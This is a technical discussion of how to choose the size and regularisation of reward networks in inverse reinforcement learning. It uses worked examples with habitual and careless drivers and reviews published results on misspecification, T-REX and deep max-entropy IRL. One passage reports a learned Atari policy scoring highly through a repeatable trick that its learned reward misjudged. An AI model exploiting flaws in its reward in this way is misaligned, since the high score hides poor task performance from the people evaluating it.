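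| Distance between separately trained networks | Several training runs and plausible new transitions | Rewards that the data leave undetermined | Errors that all the networks share |

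## Choosing the network by how well observed behaviour matches true behaviour

Li and Burdick say that the choice of approximator depends on how well the observed motion matches the true motion. The rule is hard to apply because "true" could mean either the demonstrator's usual behaviour or the behaviour that would best serve the demonstrator's goals, and a recording can be close to one but far from the other.

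Sampling noise, the demonstrator's mistakes and missing states can each cause a mismatch, and each needs a different response:

- For sampling noise, collect more recordings of the same kind, and use a more restricted network until they are available.
- For mistakes relative to the demonstrator's own goals, use a better model of the demonstrator, or evidence other than behaviour.
- For states the demonstrator never visited, collect recordings there or in states that resemble them in the relevant ways.

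A state can also be missing by chance. If a driver uses a certain road on 5% of her routes, there is a 60% chance that none of ten recorded routes includes it, but only a 0.6% chance that none of 100 does. If she never uses the road, it will be missing however many routes are recorded.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures how much an expert's behaviour changes when the reward changes slightly. Where behaviour does not change at all, as with potential shaping, no number of trajectories can reveal the reward, so the paper's algorithm chooses the conditions under which the expert demonstrates the task. It first tries every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should add the most information where it has gathered the least. Starting positions count as part of the environment, so the algorithm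 could have a driver start south of the river. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they do not cover a network that learns its own features.

### Two drivers with the same error rate

Suppose two drivers repeatedly choose between a quick new road and a slow old one, and both want to save time. The careless driver sometimes misses the turn, so she takes the quick road only 70% of the time. The habitual driver takes the old road 70% of the time because she has always done so. A flexible network fits this choice separately, using the Boltzmann model with b = 1. The fitted preference for the quick road is the log odds of taking it, which approaches ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the careless driver and −0.85 for the habitual one.

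| Recorded choices | Careless driver: range of about 95% of estimates | Careless driver: estimate favours the quick road | Habitual driver: range of about 95% of estimates | Habitual driver: estimate favours the quick road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 to 2.20 | 85% | −2.20 to 0.41 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.45 to 1.32 | over 99.99% | −1.32 to −0.45 | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.72 to 0.98 | almost always | −0.98 to −0.72 | almost never |

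With ten choices, the estimate is uncertain for both drivers, and the choices are evenly split about 10% of the time. With 1,000 choices, the network has almost certainly learned the right preference from the careless driver and the wrong one from the habitual driver.

The held-out loss does not distinguish the two cases. With enough data, it approaches 0.61 nats for both drivers because their choices are equally predictable. The Boltzmann model also cannot represent the habitual driver's real situation. With b above 0, it always makes the higher-valued action more likely, so it can explain her choices only by giving the old road a higher value.

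### When more data justify more capacity

A short calculation shows when a network has enough data to fit a state separately instead of pooling it with similar ones. Suppose there are n recorded choices in a state, and the agent takes a given action with probability p. The variance of a separate estimate of the log odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)). Pooling the state with many similar ones removes most of this variance, but introduces an error d, the difference between the state's own log odds and the average for the group. The separate estimate has the lower expected squared error when

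$$n>\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With p = 0.7, about 19 choices per state are enough to justify separating states that differ from the average by 0.5, while a difference of 0.1 requires about 476. More data from the careless driver therefore justify a network that makes finer distinctions.

The same calculation shows when a larger network would better predict the habitual driver's choices, but not when it would better recover her goals. If her log odds would have been 0.85 without the habit, the habit adds an error of about −1.7 to the estimate, and this error does not depend on n.

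A smaller network can sometimes average out a habit. Suppose a driver passes ten similar intersections equally often. She takes the better road 70% of the time at nine of them but, out of habit, only 30% of the time at the tenth. A network that cannot distinguish the intersections fits the average rate of 66% and correctly ranks the better road higher at all ten. A larger network with enough data wrongly ranks it lower at the tenth. Li and Burdick's warning about high capacity makes sense in this situation. But the driver might have a good reason for behaving differently at the tenth intersection, such as a nearby school. The small network would then erase a real preference, and the recorded choices do not show whether the difference is a habit or a preference.

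### Modelling the demonstrator's mistakes

A researcher who knows about the habit can correct for it. Suppose the habitual driver also chooses between pairs of equally fast roads, one familiar and one new, and takes the familiar road 85% of the time. Familiarity then adds ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 to a road's log odds. Adding 1.73 to her apparent preference of −0.85 for the quick road gives 0.89, so the corrected estimate rightly favours the quick road. This assumes that familiarity has the same effect in both kinds of choice. Once the model includes the habit, more data again improve the estimate of her goals.

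*Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent. The tests used randomly generated environments and a driving simulation. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes the person saw both rewards infers that the nearby one must be almost as good.

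Researchers disagree about how accurate the model has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's inaccuracy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behaviour, which is the extra log loss per choice from using the model's probabilities instead of the person's. If the model assigns a 70% probability to the habitual driver taking the quick road, its divergence is 0.34 nats.

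Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any recorded dataset, they construct a demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, but not almost identical ones. They consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

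Their positive result limits the average error in the reward parameters θ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ* and π* are the true parameters and policy, θ̃ is the estimate, and π̃ is the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least a minimum amount as the parameters change. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the human model were correct, which excludes sampling noise and missing states.

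In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model of the demonstrator became more accurate. Some of the simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were short-sighted or still learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Reward inference located the landing pad more accurately when the assumed model was closer to a policy that imitated these players.

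This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward network could instead explain the crashes by giving high reward to the places where they happened. The theorem also does not cover ordinary multi-layer networks, because it requires strong log-concavity, which rules out two different sets of parameters giving every action the same probability. In these networks, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output.

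*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* is more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward. It criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters, since rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' positive result also concerns average error under favourable assumptions, whereas the more pessimistic analysis concerns what can be guaranteed for every reward function under consideration.

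*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving a behavioural model either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it is difficult because the same choices can reflect either a preference or a mistake. The habitual driver might like the old road, or she might want to save time but take it out of habit. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the simplest joint explanation cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a smaller network to separate goals from mistakes. The choices between equally fast roads help because the researcher already knows that neither road saves time.

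The demonstrator's behaviour may also change during the recordings. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on human suboptimality assumed a fixed policy. If a driver takes the quick road 30% of the time in the first half of the recordings and 70% in the second, the pooled data show no preference, although she is learning to prefer it.

A robot can also ask for demonstrations that address a particular weakness in the data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks the person to pay attention to features that the first demonstrations left underspecified. The model then assumes that the person acted more rationally with respect to those features than to the rest. For example, a driver asked to pay attention to travel time might take the quick road much more often.

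### Evidence from ranked demonstrations

Rankings can show that a demonstrator's most common behaviour is not the best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. A new policy then learns from the trained network's rewards.

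T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations for each game. The demonstrations were recorded at different stages of a learning agent's training and ranked by their true scores. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the average score of the new policies.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
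| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. Brown and colleagues suggest that the many pairwise rankings act as a strong regulariser. For most games, they trained the network on 6,000 pairs of short excerpts, but all the labels came from 12 demonstrations, which form only 66 pairs. In tests on simulated robots, they also averaged five separately trained networks to reduce overfitting.

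The method did not prevent overfitting entirely. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive win or loss, even though the new policy scored slightly better than the best demonstration. In Q*bert, the learned reward also matched the true score poorly on play that was better than the demonstrations. The policy scored highly there by using a trick that it could repeat indefinitely and that appeared in no demonstration, so a high score does not prove that the learned reward is accurate.

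T-REX did not need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, their judgments were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A passenger could rank the habitual driver's trips by arrival time. Trips on the quick road would rank higher even though they are less common. But if every recorded trip used the old road, the rankings could not show that the quick road is better. Brown and colleagues' demonstrations were well suited to the method because they came from an agent that was improving at the task, so the better ones showed which changes in behaviour led to a higher score.

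### An early comparison of approximators

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) compared neural networks with other ways of representing a reward when the demonstrator makes random mistakes, as the careless driver does. The demonstrations followed the optimal policy, except that 30% of the actions were random. The demonstrator had five actions to choose from, so it still took the optimal one at least 76% of the time, assuming the random actions were drawn evenly.

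Wulfmeier and colleagues used the *expected value difference* as their main measure. It is the value lost, under the true reward, by optimising the learned reward instead. They calculated it in the training world and in new, randomly generated worlds.

The network was mainly compared with a Gaussian process, which predicts the reward of a state from the rewards of states with similar features. The first benchmark, Objectworld, was a 32 × 32 grid whose reward rule combined a cell's distances from objects of two colours. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. A linear reward model could not represent the rule well.

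In the second benchmark, Binaryworld, each cell was red or blue, and its reward depended on the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell could therefore reverse the reward. The Gaussian process smoothed over these sharp changes because it predicts similar rewards for similar blocks. It would have needed many more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible blocks. The network did much better, apparently because it learned that only the number of blue cells mattered.

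Wulfmeier and colleagues also added irrelevant colours to Objectworld. Both methods performed well, but the network overfitted very slightly more as the number of irrelevant features grew. The paper does not include figures for this test. A deeper network that had to learn the spatial features from the raw grid needed more demonstrations but approached the accuracy of the version with ready-made features.

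In these benchmarks, the best approximator depended on the amount of data and on whether its assumptions suited the true reward. The benchmarks are less informative about the best network size, because Wulfmeier and colleagues did not report results for a range of sizes. The benchmarks also cannot show how the methods would respond to a demonstrator with consistent habits.

### Why a small network is not always the safer choice

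A small network may be unable to represent the true reward. This *approximation error* remains however much data is available, as with the linear model in Objectworld. A small network is also not necessarily more stable. Fu and colleagues found that small value networks reached TD-overfitting at smaller batch sizes than large networks did, and Wu and colleagues obtained better image generators from larger pretrained reward models.

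Error on new data can also fall again as a model grows beyond the size at which it fits the training data exactly, a pattern known as *double descent*. A calculation for linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 noisy measurements with independent, normally distributed inputs. Training finds the weights that fit the measurements best and, if several sets fit equally well, chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table gives the average prediction error due to noise, as a multiple of the noise variance.

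| Number of weights | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

A model with about 100 weights has few ways to fit the measurements, and an exact fit may need very large weights. A model with 1,000 weights can fit them exactly in many ways. The exact fit with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them, but it also shrinks the true pattern. If all the inputs matter equally, this fit retains on average only a tenth of the true weights' sum of squares. A large model predicts well only if training favours the right kind of pattern.

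Training tends to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, which is called *implicit bias*. In linear regression, every gradient descent update is a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the weights in directions absent from the data. If the weights start at zero, they stay at zero in those directions, and gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data. With random starting weights, training leaves the initial predictions in those directions unchanged.

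Something similar can happen to a reward network in unvisited states, where the implicit bias acts as an unstated assumption about the reward. An explicit assumption is not necessarily better. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* argues that the most popular prior over rewards in the literature is biased.

Double descent in regression does not establish that larger reward networks are safe. Li and Burdick's results are not an example of double descent, because their networks were far too small to memorise two million recorded steps. Orsini and colleagues found that narrower discriminators did better with human demonstrations, so extra width can do harm. Even when a large network averages out random mistakes in the observed behaviour, nothing in its training removes a consistent habit.

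### What the theory of very wide reward networks proves

Zhang and colleagues analyse *overparameterised* IRL, in which the reward network is extremely wide. Their theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer of m units, where training changes only the weights leading into that layer.

Most of their results concern optimisation. Zeng and colleagues had already proved that a similar algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes in the weights no longer improve the fit. Zhang and colleagues prove a comparable result for an algorithm that estimates the values with a neural network. They also show that the training problem becomes almost concave in the reward weights as m grows, so a stationary point is close to the best possible fit to the recorded demonstrations. Convergence may be slow. The number of steps in their guarantee grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted error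 ε multiplies it by 256.

These theorems do not limit overfitting, because the best possible fit to ten choices may still be wrong. One further result, a corollary, does address finite demonstrations. It states that the learned reward's expected log-likelihood is within ε of the true reward's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of expert trajectories is at least

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2m^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

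This result deserves caution. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 738 trajectories for a network with 10 hidden units, 8 for 100 units, and less than one for 1,000 units. It would be surprising if width alone reduced the data requirement this much. The proof sketch applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the difference between a sample average and its expected value, to the learned reward. The inequality holds for a reward chosen before seeing the data, but training fits the reward to the data. A valid argument has to cover every reward that training might have produced, which is normally where the network's capacity enters, but the sketch omits this step.

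Even if the corollary is correct, it limits only the difference in likelihood, not the harm the learned reward could do in a new environment. Zhang and colleagues did not test for that harm either. They trained on one expert trajectory per robot and tested the policies learned alongside the reward in the original environment, where these came close to the expert's return on three of the four robots. Their reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, far narrower than the networks in the theorems.

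Stronger guarantees exist for simpler rewards that are linear in known features. For these rewards, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the reward parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert demonstrations. This error gives more weight to parameter changes that affect behaviour more.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* covers more flexible functions, including neural networks. Its method estimates the expert's policy and then the Q-function, and its bound on the reward error has a separate term for each step. Capacity affects the bound through the accuracy of these two estimates. The result assumes a maximum-entropy expert and adds constraints that select one reward from all those that fit the expert's behaviour, so it does not show that the selected reward is the expert's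 own.

### A procedure for choosing the network

No published formula gives a network size based on the quality of the recordings. The following procedure combines the evidence above with the tests for overfitting.

1. Choose the input features. Include whatever the demonstrator could see and plausibly cared about, and remove details that merely identify a particular route or recording. If an important feature is available only in raw images, expect to need more demonstrations. For transfer to a new environment, prefer features that have the same meaning there.

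2. Choose the size. Start with a linear model and increase the size until the loss on withheld trajectories stops improving by more than its margin of error. Repeat this with different amounts of data and different starting weights. Include at least one network well beyond the apparent optimum, in case the error falls again.

3. Set the regularisation strength. Take a network somewhat larger than necessary and compare several weight penalties and stopping times on the withheld trajectories. This adjusts capacity more gradually than removing units and leaves the network able to represent sharp changes in reward. Stronger regularisation is worth trying when the demonstrators are people, but a low held-out loss cannot show that it has removed their habits.

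4. Check the demonstrator model. Observe the demonstrator in a few choices where the better option is already known, and compare the mistakes with those the model predicts. If they are consistent, add the habit or false belief to the model. If several explanations remain plausible, fit a reward under each and compare the policies that result. Large differences mean that the conclusions depend on the demonstrator model, and changing the size of the network will not resolve this.

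5. Collect the kind of data that addresses the remaining error. If the held-out loss is still falling as trajectories are added, record more of the same behaviour. If the problem is a habit, look for demonstrators who do not share it, or ask people to rank trajectories that include alternatives to it. If separately trained networks disagree about unvisited states, record demonstrations from new starting points or in changed environments.

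6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new data, because the best capacity may have changed. Then freeze the reward and train a new policy on it in the conditions where it will be used. If the policy fails there despite a low held-out loss, return to the demonstrator model and the coverage of the data before changing the network's size again.
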